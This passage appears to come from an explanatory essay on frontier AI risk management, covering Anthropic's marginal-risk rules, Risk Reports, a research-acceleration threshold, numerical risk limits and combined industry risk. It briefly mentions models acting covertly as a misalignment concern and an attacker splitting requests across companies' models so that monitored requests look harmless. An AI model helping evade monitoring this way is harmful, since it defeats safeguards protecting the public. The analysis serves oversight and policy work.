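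The policy also has rules for marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic must say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards and say what it has done to warn the public. When the marginal risk argument is a major part of the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, must approve the report as well as the chief executive.

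GovAI points out that Anthropic can decide to proceed and still use a Risk Report to signal that the industry's total risk is unacceptably high. This is more candid than omitting the total, but it reduces the risk only if somebody acts on the warning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that it has considered enough of the ways they could cause harm. One limitation the report lists is that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. The case centres on Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which employees were already using heavily. The report covers Anthropic's other models in about a page. That may be reasonable if they are much less dangerous, but the total risk would also depend on how many there are and how widely people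 use them.

Anthropic says Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". However, its published ratings for whole categories of risk are words, such as "low" for misalignment and "low but still not negligible" for known kinds of biological weapon, so they cannot be added together. In an outside review, METR questioned a Risk Report's method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

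A decision in November shows why it matters whether a company assesses a single model or the whole series. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. For example, if developers normally increase effective compute ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase in the same time. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

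Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. If Anthropic had looked only at one model at a time, it would not yet have raised the alarm. What should happen after the alarm is less clear. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model, and by Anthropic's account Mythos 5.2 isn't one. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

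### Limits in numbers

Some researchers want developers to state in advance how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. None scored 25 per cent or more for defining a limit on risk, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The study came from SaferAI, a non-profit, and three of the researchers (Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray) also helped to write the proposal that supplied the criteria. The scores therefore partly show how far companies had adopted one group's ideas. The study predates Anthropic's current policy.

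Under that proposal, by Campos and colleagues, a developer would set a maximum probability for harm of a given severity, then turn that limit into pairs of measurements, one of the model's capability and one of its safeguards. The developer might decide that once a model scores above the human experts on the virology test, its safeguards must stop at least 999 of 1,000 attempts by skilled testers to get dangerous help. If the safeguards stopped only 990, the developer would have to pause. These figures are invented, and a real developer would have to show why meeting its own figures kept the risk below its limit.

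An explicit limit makes it easier to notice when a developer lowers its standards. If a developer raised its limit from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, outsiders could see that it had doubled the risk it was willing to impose. They couldn't see such a change if the limit were described only as an "acceptable" level of risk.

Knowing whether a company is within its limit is harder. Suppose frontier models have been in use for three years without a particular disaster. By the calculation used earlier for drug trials, that record can't rule out a yearly chance as high as 63 per cent, so it can't show whether one release has added 0.3 percentage points. Any such figure has to come from models of how the disaster might happen and from expert judgement, and experts disagree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable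 scientific consensus" in the field.

For now, a numerical limit on risk is probably more useful as a public promise than as a measurement. A developer could support it with crude limits that an inspector can check, like a limit on the tonnage of chlorine. For example, the developer could cap how many agents work at once with internet access.

### What no single developer can count

Even if every company kept to its own limit, the total risk would depend on how many companies there were. If the limit were 0.1 per cent a year each, five companies could together impose a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year, and ten about 1 per cent. To hold the total at 0.5 per cent, someone would have to divide it among the companies, as with other risk budgets, and reduce each company's share when a new one arrived.

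No developer has the information to estimate the combined risk of all companies' models. It doesn't know what unreleased models its competitors are using internally, or how well their safeguards work. An attacker might use one company's model to plan an attack and another's to solve the technical problems, so that the requests each company monitors all look harmless. If a developer publishes its model's weights, nobody can count the copies or track how people have modified them. Companies that train models in similar ways might also find the same fault in all of them at once, and switching to a competitor's model would then not help.

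Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. This would put the evidence in one place, but a body that checked each argument separately could still approve all eight releases in the earlier example. It would need to keep a running total of risk from a fixed date, as suggested earlier for reactor changes, and define each disaster the same way for every company. It could also ask each company which competitors' releases it was using to justify its own, and check whether any two companies were citing each other.
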